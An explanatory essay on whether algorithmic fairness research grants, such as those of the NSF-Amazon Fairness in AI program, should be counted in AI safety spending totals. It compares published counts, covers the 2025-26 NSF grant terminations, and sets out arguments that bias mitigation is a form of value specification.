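# Whether algorithmic fairness grants belong in AI safety research spending totals

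## What fairness grants pay for

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether automated decisions treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to correct the systems that do. Often these are decisions that officials or managers used to make, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. AI safety research is a looser term. Some people use it for all work on making AI systems reliable and harmless, while others reserve it for work on the risks from advanced AI, especially the risk that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Governments fund both fairness and safety research, and they often fund fairness as part of trustworthy AI, the official umbrella term for AI that is safe, reliable, interpretable, private and fair.

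Kogod School of Business (2021), part of American University in Washington, announced that two of its professors and a colleague in Florida had won nearly $1 million for a three-year project called "Using Machine Learning to Address Structural Bias in Personnel Selection". The project resembles safety research in that it aims to stop AI systems from harming people, but these systems help employers choose among job applicants, and few people worry about losing control of them. A broad total of spending on AI safety research would include the award, along with other work on fairness, privacy and similar topics, while a narrow total would leave it out and count only work on risks from advanced AI. A compiler could also enter the award at a discount, counting only a fraction of the money because the project bears only partly on AI safety.

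Whether fairness grants belong in AI safety research spending totals depends a good deal on what researchers do with them. Here, a fairness grant means a research award whose main stated aim is to measure or reduce unfair treatment of people by AI systems.

### Narrow classifiers and fairness metrics

Much of this research concerns narrow classifiers, which are models that make one fixed kind of decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The model takes in facts about a person (income, debts, payment history) and produces a score, such as the estimated chance of default. A rule then turns the score into a decision, for instance by approving everyone whose estimated chance is below 10 percent. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits a US online lending platform that works this way, with software approving loans and setting interest rates without human intervention.

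A fairness metric is a number that compares such a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. Two of the best known are demographic parity and equalized odds. A made-up example shows how they differ. A lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among them | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
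| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among them | 8 (20%) | 12 (20%) |
| All approvals | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. This lender fails because it approves 56 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other. Auditors often express the gap as a ratio, here 44 divided by 56, or about 0.79. According to Coots and colleagues, these ratios are the most common way to assess fairness in algorithmic lending, although a low ratio may simply reflect a real difference in creditworthiness.

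Equalized odds accounts for that difference by requiring equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and separately among people who would default. The same lender passes because it approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default in each group.

Suppose the lender also wants demographic parity, and approves 12 more people from group B, of whom 4 would repay. Both groups now have an approval rate of 56 percent. But the lender is approving 36 of group B's 40 good borrowers (90 percent) and 20 of its 60 bad ones (33 percent), so equalized odds no longer holds. Researchers have proved that common fairness metrics conflict whenever groups differ in their underlying rates, except in special cases. A lender can check demographic parity from its record of decisions alone, but to check equalized odds it would also have to know whether the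 applicants it refused would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out.

Coots and colleagues used a third test. Using repayment records for 79,251 loans made in 2019, they compared the profit on loans to different groups, reasoning that a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same return from each. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Black borrowers and men were therefore getting favorable terms relative to their actual risk. Both groups were among the riskiest, and the lender had set them some of its highest target returns, which is evidence against the explanation that it accepted lower returns because they were safer.

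The researchers traced the gaps partly to miscalibration, meaning that predicted risks did not match actual default rates. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, which excluded race and gender. This model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender would correct the error but break US fair-lending law. Even when a system only prices personal loans, someone has to choose between ignoring race and gender and predicting equally well for everyone.

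### Where researchers intervene

Bias mitigation means changing data, training or outputs so that a fairness metric improves.

Work on the data comes first in the pipeline. Researchers can collect more examples from a group that the model serves badly, give that group's existing examples more weight, or transform the inputs so that they carry less information about group membership. Vishnu Boddeti of Michigan State University received $331,698 for a project of the last type, one of 13 fairness grants from 2022 listed in Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. The project looks for ways to encode faces that keep the information a recognition system needs and drop information that could lead to discrimination. It also studies how much usefulness a designer has to give up to do this.

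Researchers can instead change the training objective. Training normally searches for the model with the fewest errors. With a fairness constraint, it searches for the most accurate model that also meets a set condition, for example that approval rates in two groups differ by at most two percentage points. In the standard version, a tighter constraint reduces accuracy. Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania, who hold another of the grants that Amazon Science lists, object that this framing sets "the interests of different stakeholders against one another", and they are trying to avoid the trade-off in their project. Hiring algorithms involve a related trade-off. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* reports that statistical adjustments to shrink score gaps between groups must create predictive bias "as a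 mathematical certainty", meaning that the same score comes to predict different performance for members of different groups.

The last option is to leave the trained model alone and move the decision threshold. The made-up lender did this when it lowered the threshold for group B to approve 12 more people. Moving a threshold requires no retraining, but setting a separate one for each group requires the lender to use group membership when it makes a decision, which US lenders may not do with race or gender. Thresholds also complicate measurement, because a model can look fair at one threshold and unfair at another. Tianbao Yang's group at the University of Iowa received $500,000 to develop fairness metrics that do not depend on the threshold, and matching training procedures.

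### Three ideas from the wider debate

Value specification means stating what a system should aim at or respect in a form it can be trained on. For example, "treat applicants fairly" has to be turned into a rule such as "approve the same share of good borrowers in every group," and anyone who writes that rule has decided which kind of fairness matters. Training then pushes the model toward the rule as written, even if it leaves out part of what people meant.

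Preference learning tries to avoid having to write down what people want by inferring it from their choices or comparisons. Typically, a person sees two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

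Much of the disagreement about fairness grants concerns transfer, the degree to which a result about one kind of system holds for, or helps with, another. A general agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps on open-ended tasks. To fix a software fault, it might read the code, run tests, look things up online and rewrite several files, and it can do something its designers never listed as an option. A loan model has two possible outputs, so it can be wrong only by choosing the wrong one.

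### The NSF-Amazon program

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, ran a program whose awards were all made under the heading of fairness. According to *Chouldechova, Zhu Awarded Research Grant on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (Kizielewicz, 2020), Amazon approached NSF with the idea in 2017. *Amazon and NSF Collaborate to Accelerate Fairness in AI Research* (2019), by Amazon vice president Natarajan, announced that the company and NSF would each commit up to $10 million over three years. Henry Kautz, whose NSF division oversaw the program, also put the contributions at about $10 million each, or about $20 million in total, in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*. NSF alone chose the winners, through its usual peer review.

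The first call for proposals, the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019), gave the goal as "trustworthy AI systems that are readily accepted and deployed". It invited work on designing fairness into systems, detecting and reducing bias, and transparency, explainability and accountability, as well as proofs that certain fairness criteria are inconsistent with one another. The last call, published under the same title in 2021, kept nearly all of this and asked every applicant to explain how the research would reach real systems. In it, the agency also acknowledged that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that choosing among them requires policy makers, managers and the justice system as well as computer scientists.

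Neither list of topics mentions advanced AI or loss of control, and both omit some research that a broad total would include. Both calls direct proposals centered on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting individuals' data, to a separate NSF program on cybersecurity, so anyone who wants to include privacy research in the total has to look for it elsewhere in the agency's accounts.

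In its 2019 call, the agency planned to make six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million each. In 2021 it planned 10 to 12 awards of $600,000 to $1 million each. The planned budget was $7.6 million in both years, and projects could run for up to three years.

NSF announced 34 grants in three cohorts. Amazon Science counts 21 in the first two, and the National Science Foundation's *NSF and Amazon collaborate to advance fairness in AI* (2021) lists 11 for the second, which leaves 10 for the first, in 2020. The third cohort, in 2022, had 13. A total dollar figure is available only for the third cohort, which the National Science Foundation's *NSF and Amazon continue collaboration that strengthens and supports fairness* (2022) puts at "up to $9.5 million".

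Adding up the individual awards gives a different answer because the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon paid each project separately, NSF through a grant and Amazon through a contract or a gift. NSF warns in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that the budgets in its award listings include only its own portion. Maryland Today's *Researchers Work to Make Artificial Intelligence Genuinely Fair* gives both portions for two University of Maryland projects: $625,000 from NSF and $375,000 from Amazon for one on graduate admissions, and $393,000 from NSF and $235,000 from Amazon for one on machine translation. NSF's share is about five eighths in each case.

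Amazon Science lists the same two projects at $625,000 and $392,993, so its figures for 2022 appear to be the NSF portions too. For all 13 projects they add up to $6,255,099. The announced $9.5 million is about half as much again. (The five-eighths split cannot have applied to every project. It would put the University of Pittsburgh's, listed at $755,098, at about $1.2 million, which is above the ceiling in the call.)

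There is a similar gap in the figures for 2021. The trade publication ExecutiveBiz put that year's grants at between $375,000 and $625,000, while two of the winning universities each reported about $1 million. The universities most likely included Amazon's money, since $625,000 is five eighths of $1 million. A total of government spending should therefore use the lower figures, and a total of all funding for the research should use the higher ones. A total that mixes amounts from award listings and university press releases would probably include Amazon's money for some grants but not others.

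The projects vary more than the program's name suggests. The hiring project at American University is close to a standard algorithmic fairness project. The team explained on its website, Robust Analytics (2021), that people who design hiring procedures in the United States rely on employment law and on findings from the social and behavioral sciences. The team planned to connect those findings to the design of machine learning algorithms. New York University's *NSF Amazon Fairness in AI Award* (2021) describes a $1 million project to build tools that help public agencies make fair decisions in housing, criminal justice and health.

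A project from the first cohort is much closer to preference learning. UT Austin School of Information's *FAI* describes a collaborative award of $581,013 for work that starts from the fairness principles of the people involved rather than from a ready-made metric. The researchers planned to develop methods for finding out what those people consider fair, turn the answers into new fairness measures, and develop ways to balance these against existing measures of fairness and accuracy. Finally, they would use human feedback to help correct models already in use. Yiling Chen and Ariel Procaccia at Harvard, who received $560,345 in the 2022 round, also start from people's preferences, which they represent as utility functions. They planned to build the results into systems that inform decisions about where to resettle refugees.

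At least one award fits the fairness label poorly. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University received $625,000 for a method of choosing treatments for critically ill patients at risk of seizures. The award was one of the two largest in the 2022 list after Pittsburgh's, and it made up a tenth of the NSF money listed for that year. The description that Amazon Science reproduces is about letting doctors see how the system combined the data. It does not mention fairness or compare groups of people by race, gender or any similar trait. A compiler who sorts by program would file this award under fairness, but one who reads the description would probably file it under interpretability, which is much easier to include in a narrow total.

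The program closed to new applicants on August 3, 2021, and NSF has archived the call. The 2022 projects could run for up to three years, so a spending total for 2026 would include little or nothing from the program unless NSF extended some of them. A total for 2020 to 2022 would include all 34 awards if it counted each in the year it was announced.

Britain has also funded fairness work through a competition. In October 2023 the government opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which offered up to £400,000 in total for projects that tackle bias and discrimination in AI systems, with a maximum of £130,000 per winner. The total was roughly half of what a single project could receive under the last NSF-Amazon call.

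## How existing counts of AI safety research treat fairness

The NSF-Amazon awards are easy to find because they share a program name, but NSF's ordinary computing programs also fund fairness work. Anyone counting those awards has to read abstracts one at a time or estimate from a sample. Two published counts of AI safety research include fairness in some form, and two others leave it out.

### Counts that include fairness

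The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates how much of NSF's AI money went to trustworthy AI in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The federation, a Washington think tank, searched the awards of NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of which had little to do with AI. Analysts read the titles and abstracts of 100 randomly chosen awards from each year and sorted each award by its main research direction. They counted interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy as trustworthy AI. The remaining categories were capabilities, applications of existing AI, and "other" for awards that were not about AI.

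Fairness and interpretability each received about 2 percent of the directorate's AI money. Robustness received about 6 percent, and privacy grew from under 1 percent in 2018 to over 6 percent in 2022. Together the four usually made up 10 to 15 percent. Including awards with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the figure to about 18 percent over the five years.

The 2 percent figure is rough because it probably rests on only a few awards. If fairness awards were of average size, 2 percent would be two awards in a 100-award sample, or about ten over five years, and fewer after the analysts removed awards that weren't about AI. A true share from about 1 to 4 percent could plausibly produce such a sample. The analysts also warn that they relied heavily on individual judgment to sort the awards.

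The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts papers instead of dollars. ETO defines AI safety research as work that helps AI systems carry out their "intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Fairness research qualifies largely because of the word "intended". ETO assumes that the designers of a credit-scoring algorithm do not intend it to discriminate illegally. An algorithm that does discriminate illegally is therefore not working as intended, and research on fixing it counts as safety research.

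ETO's definition covers only some fairness research. It includes work on undesired bias and on making AI systems follow a specific, defined conception of fairness. It ordinarily excludes arguments about what fairness should mean and research that uses AI to correct existing unfairness elsewhere. The definition would split the NSF-Amazon program. Boddeti's face-encoding project would count. NSF also invited proofs that fairness criteria are inconsistent with one another, which might not count. New York University's tools for helping public agencies make fair decisions could go either way. ETO also excludes most privacy research, which the Federation of American Scientists included, so two broad totals can differ a good deal even if they treat fairness the same way.

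ETO's staff could not read every AI paper, so they applied the definition to a set of articles by hand and used their labels to build a classifier. They wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to guess which articles were about safety. They kept a rule only if at least 74 percent of the articles it picked out were about safety. They then used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained the classifier on those labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in their database.

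ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Its notable clusters included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, as well as topics such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Both editions put safety at about 2 percent of AI research. Neither gives the number of fairness articles, so readers cannot get a total without fairness by subtracting them from these counts.

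ETO's 2 percent is the share of AI papers worldwide that concern any kind of safety, while the Federation of American Scientists' figure is the share of one NSF directorate's AI money that went to fairness alone. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) gave ETO's figures for 2017 to 2021 as 5 percent of AI papers by American authors and 1 percent in China. According to Semafor, ETO's researchers deliberately chose a definition of safety that included more than existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Some people in the field have criticized this wider use of "AI safety" and others have praised it.

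### Counts that leave fairness out

An overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, covers only research on reducing risks from advanced AI. It explicitly excludes fairness, along with privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on the labor market. Most of the data come from the grant databases of philanthropic funders. The largest, Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. For four companies, the overview calculates a total of about $32 million a year by multiplying the estimated size of each safety team by the cost of an employee.

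This total includes little public money. The author estimated academic research that the philanthropic funders hadn't already paid for at about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure includes only academics linked to the philanthropic community that funds much of the field, and the high figure adds other academics. Gavin Leech instead counted academic work at a discount. For 2023, the author added $10 million from a new NSF program on the safety of learning systems, which Open Philanthropy partly funded.

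The other narrow count is of papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published in 2026, covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning frontier AI and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend)
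- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the total. Its share grew from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

Because each paper gets only one class, a paper on fairness in large language models has to count as either fairness or safety. The researchers call this boundary "inherently fuzzy". Interpretability is the largest topic in the safety class, with 657 papers, even though explainability belongs to a different class. A paper on how a language model represents gender internally could plausibly be classed as fairness, safety or explainability. The researchers published the classifier's reasoning for every paper, so anyone compiling a spending total can at least check its choices.

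In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyze 3,550 papers and also start from a division between AI safety and AI ethics. They describe four ways of dealing with the tension between them: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", meaning work on problems that connect the two fields. They favor the last. A classifier that allows only one class per paper cannot record bridging work, so a count built on it will probably make the fields look more separate than they are.

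The conference post reports the size of the safety class but not that of the fairness class. For every 1 percent of accepted papers that are about fairness, or about 558 papers, including them would raise the safety count by about 24 percent. The effect would be much larger in the early years. From 2019 to 2022 the conferences accepted 16,042 papers, of which only 114 were about safety in the narrow sense. If 1 percent of the papers in those years were about fairness, including them would more than double the count.

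The definition may also affect how fast the field seems to grow. ETO's broad count roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, while the narrow conference count grew elevenfold, from 9 papers in 2019 to 101 in 2023. The two are hard to compare directly because ETO covers far more publications than the three conferences in the narrow count. But a broad count would probably grow more slowly in percentage terms anyway, because it includes topics that already had a sizable literature.

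### What the choice does to a total

The Federation of American Scientists puts NSF's spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year. If 2 percent of this went to fairness, NSF spent about $16 million a year on it. NSF's commitment to its program with Amazon is about $3.3 million a year, roughly a fifth of that. The commitment may understate what NSF eventually paid, since the program's listed awards for 2022 alone total almost $6.3 million, but that is still only about two fifths of the estimate. Someone who searched for fairness grants by program name would probably miss most of the money.

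The analysts reached $16 million by applying a 2 percent share, measured only in the computing directorate, to the $800 million for all of NSF. If the computing directorate accounted for only half of the $800 million and the rest of NSF funded no fairness research, the estimate would drop to $8 million, and the 2022 awards would make up most of it. The estimate could also be too low, since NSF has a social sciences directorate, where some researchers study discrimination. The small sample adds uncertainty too, since a true share of 1 to 4 percent would mean $8 million to $32 million.

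Searching by program name also undercounts spending on trustworthy AI as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that dedicated programs received about $20 million a year. Its sample implies a total of $80 million to $120 million, again assuming that the computing directorate's shares hold across the agency.

The table uses the $16 million figure without adjustment, subtracting it from two broad totals and adding it to two narrow ones. The narrow totals are based on the funding overview's 2023 figures, which add up to roughly $145 million for all funders, including a little double counting.

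| Total | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF trustworthy AI at 10 percent, fairness removed | $80 million | $64 million | −20% |
| NSF trustworthy AI at 15 percent, fairness removed | $120 million | $104 million | −13% |
| All funders, advanced AI only, fairness added | $145 million | $161 million | +11% |
| Academic research within that total, fairness added | $11 million | $27 million | +145% |

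The decision about fairness matters less than the uncertainty in other entries when the total includes companies and philanthropists. The author's range for company spending alone is $19 million to $54 million. The decision matters a great deal for public research money, because on these figures NSF was spending more on fairness than on its new safety program. Someone using the same records could report US public funding for AI safety research as about $11 million or about $27 million, depending only on whether they counted fairness.

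ETO's headline percentage is much less sensitive. If the share is exactly 2 percent of AI research, ETO would have to remove more than a quarter of its safety articles before it rounded to 1 percent. Its count of 45,000 articles would fall with every article removed, so the definition matters more to a compiler who uses the count than to one who uses the percentage.

### Fairness awards since 2025

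The NSF shares from 2018 to 2022 are out of date. In April 2025 the agency began terminating grants, including some for research on bias and discrimination, so multiplying its current AI budget by 2 percent would not reliably estimate what it spends on fairness today.

NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) includes an April 18 statement ruling out research whose impact is "limited to subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics". The agency said it would still support research on such characteristics when studying them was "intrinsic to the research question" and fit its priorities. A fairness researcher could argue that race is intrinsic to the question of whether a loan model treats racial groups differently. But NSF did not consider appeals against award terminations, so researchers who had already lost awards could not make this argument to the agency.

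In July 2026, court filings in a lawsuit by University of California researchers showed how NSF had chosen which grants to terminate. NSF told the court that it took its search terms from a 2024 report released by Senator Ted Cruz, according to Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication. The terms included "discrimination", "prejudice" and "minority". The agency used general criteria rather than assessing each grant individually. For the Cruz report, minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee had examined 32,198 NSF grants with start dates between January 2021 and April 2024. They flagged 3,483, worth over $2.05 billion, for promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or what the staff called neo-Marxist perspectives.

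Researchers would find it hard to describe a fairness grant without words like these, since discrimination is often what they want to measure. The search terms could also catch AI research that has nothing to do with fairness. When analysts at the Federation of American Scientists sorted awards, they ignored promises to include researchers from underrepresented groups, because they wanted to know what the research would do to the models. A keyword search doesn't make this distinction, so it could flag a robustness project because of a paragraph about recruiting students.

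None of the published tallies shows how many fairness grants NSF ended. COSSA, an association that represents the social sciences, counted 1,752 terminations worth $1.4 billion on the agency's list as of May 21, 2025 (*NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*). The science education directorate lost 839 grants and the social science directorate 320, which leaves 593 for the rest of NSF, including computing. In *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025) used keywords to classify 1,986 terminated grants and labeled 68.3 percent of them, and 56.7 percent of those in the computing directorate, as focused on DEI. But "DEI" here covers efforts to broaden participation in science as well as research on unequal treatment, so neither percentage can serve as an estimate for fairness grants.

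Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who lost an award to study how AI tools could mitigate bias in medical information. This may have been a fairness grant, but if the researcher was using AI to find bias in medical texts, the project was not mainly about unfair treatment by AI systems and would fall outside the definition used here. A compiler could get a better answer by matching the award numbers of known fairness grants against the termination records.

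The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025) reported that 420 of nearly 2,000 canceled NSF grants had been reinstated, citing a count by Grant Witness, a nonprofit project that tracks canceled federal research grants. The University of California researchers won two preliminary injunctions, but in the case The Guardian covered, the judge let the cuts go ahead. In July 2026, the California researchers' lawyers were seeking a final ruling to restore their grants, and the agencies could still appeal that ruling, according to The Almanac, a local news outlet.

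NSF has also begun to disrupt grants in new ways. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that the agency suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026, saying researchers had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. The grants covered many topics. In May, Grant Witness detected the first outright termination since 2025, which appeared to target a diversity topic. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025, so counts of disrupted grants based only on official data are probably too low.

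Suppose NSF ends a three-year, $600,000 fairness grant after two years, with $200,000 unspent. A broad total that records money as researchers spend it will be $200,000 lower in the third year. The total could have stayed level if the money had gone to another safety project, but Higher Ed Dive reported that NSF told the court it did not reallocate funds from terminated grants to other projects. The narrow total stays the same because it never included the grant.

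If NSF stopped funding fairness research, the broad totals in the table would fall by 13 to 20 percent, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the government had cut research on the risks of advanced AI.

The size of the fall also depends on when a compiler records the money. Many compilers enter a grant's full value in the year NSF announces it, so the example grant would stay in the total at $600,000 unless someone corrected it. Subtracting the full value would also be wrong, because researchers had already spent $400,000. Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) avoids this problem by using the amount unspent when each grant was first disrupted. By this measure, the NSF grants that were still terminated in June 2026 had $762.46 million left to spend.

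The NSF-Amazon program probably had little money left unspent, because most of its last projects would have been nearly finished when the terminations began. Fairness research may lose more from grants that NSF never makes. Ross wrote in May 2026 that the number of new science grants had "slowed to a trickle". If that meant fewer awards for research on advanced AI, it would also reduce a narrow total.

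## Why bias mitigation may count as value specification

ETO counts some fairness research as safety research because it helps AI systems work as their designers intended. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further. They treat bias as a failure of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values or intentions, which many safety researchers regard as the center of their field. Assembled from several papers, their case has four premises:

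1. A deployed AI system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want from it.
2. When the stand-in differs from what people want, the system can harm them while doing exactly what its developers trained it to do.
3. To close the gap, people have to decide which values the system should respect and then encode them in its data, its training objective or its outputs.
4. Bias mitigation does this for systems already in use.

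If the premises hold, bias mitigation is value specification, and a spending total that includes value specification for chatbots should also include it for loan models. None of the premises depends on how capable the system is. Software that can only approve or refuse a loan can be optimized for the wrong proxy, just as a general agent can.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A medical example fits these premises best. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the US each year.

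The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Need has no single measure, and the developers trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, a figure that insurers already record. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

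Sicker patients usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The researchers point to practical barriers such as transport and child care, and to discrimination and distrust in the health system. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore understated how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

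The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness. An auditor who compared them with cost would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Even the fairness metric therefore depended on someone first deciding what the algorithm was for.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent of risk.

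| Outcome the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, although the model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

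The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the data and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84 percent reduction. When the study came out, they were still working on a version for real use.

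This case is an especially clear example for people who see bias mitigation as value specification. The researchers changed what the model was trained to predict, without inventing a learning method or adding a fairness constraint. That change required a judgment about values. The researchers acknowledge that the care program exists partly to save money, so predicting cost was a defensible choice for whoever pays for the care. Replacing that target meant deciding that illness should count for more. The new index is a compromise that still includes cost.

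The study would not appear in a total of government spending, however the compiler treats fairness, because a nonprofit, the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation, paid for it.

Doctors decided on many of the enrollments and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could explain the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9 percent. These results support an argument about violations of fairness and other norms by RAND Corporation researchers Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020). *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* argues that researchers should look for value misalignment in whole systems, which here would include the cutoffs and the doctors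 as well as the algorithm.

### When fairness metrics conflict

In the health-care case, the repair brought the algorithm closer to its stated purpose. People can also agree on what a system should predict and still disagree about what would make it fair. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose ratings are equally reliable for each group must have different error rates across them.

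The proof rests on an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.

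The identity follows from counting people in a group of N, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly rates pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong high-risk ratings by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups. A base rate of 0.5 forces a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. A base rate of 0.2 forces one of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers look like this:

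| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk among them | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Rated high risk among them | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| All high-risk ratings | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 80% | 80% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one. An official who wants equal false positive rates has to give something up. Wrongly rating 120 more people in group B would do it, but high-risk ratings there would then be right only half the time. The official could instead cut the wrong ratings in group A from 100 to 25 and keep the rest 80 percent reliable, but the tool would then miss 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders instead of 100. (A more accurate tool could avoid the extra misses, but its high-risk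 ratings would then be about 94 percent reliable in group A and 80 percent in group B.)

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, these base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

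Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. Among people given a 30 percent chance of reoffending, about 30 percent in each group should reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not reoffend. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true.

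The mathematics does not determine which metric to use. An official has to decide whether a high-risk rating should mean the same thing in every group, or whether people who will not reoffend should be equally likely to get a high-risk rating in every group. The official also has to weigh missed reoffenders against false alarms. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. A developer who ignores these questions still settles them in practice, because the finished tool will have some set of error rates.

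Even the base rates involve a choice about what to count. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, and arrests depend partly on where the police look for crime.

### Alignment as a problem of delegation

In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel divided alignment into a normative question, which values an AI system should follow, and a technical one, how to build those values into it. Choosing between conflicting fairness metrics is a normative question. In the health-care case, deciding to give illness more weight was normative, and constructing the index was technical. Researchers working on ordinary predictive models have adopted the split. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis about checking models after deployment, discusses alignment with two values, one of them distributive justice.

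In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe biased systems in health care, credit and criminal justice as examples of "social value misalignment", because these systems do not do what society wants of them. They also observe that technical alignment researchers mostly imagined one person instructing one agent, while fairness researchers often call for principles that the many people affected by a system could endorse. This contrast has since narrowed, because alignment researchers have begun to train models on feedback from people who disagree with one another.

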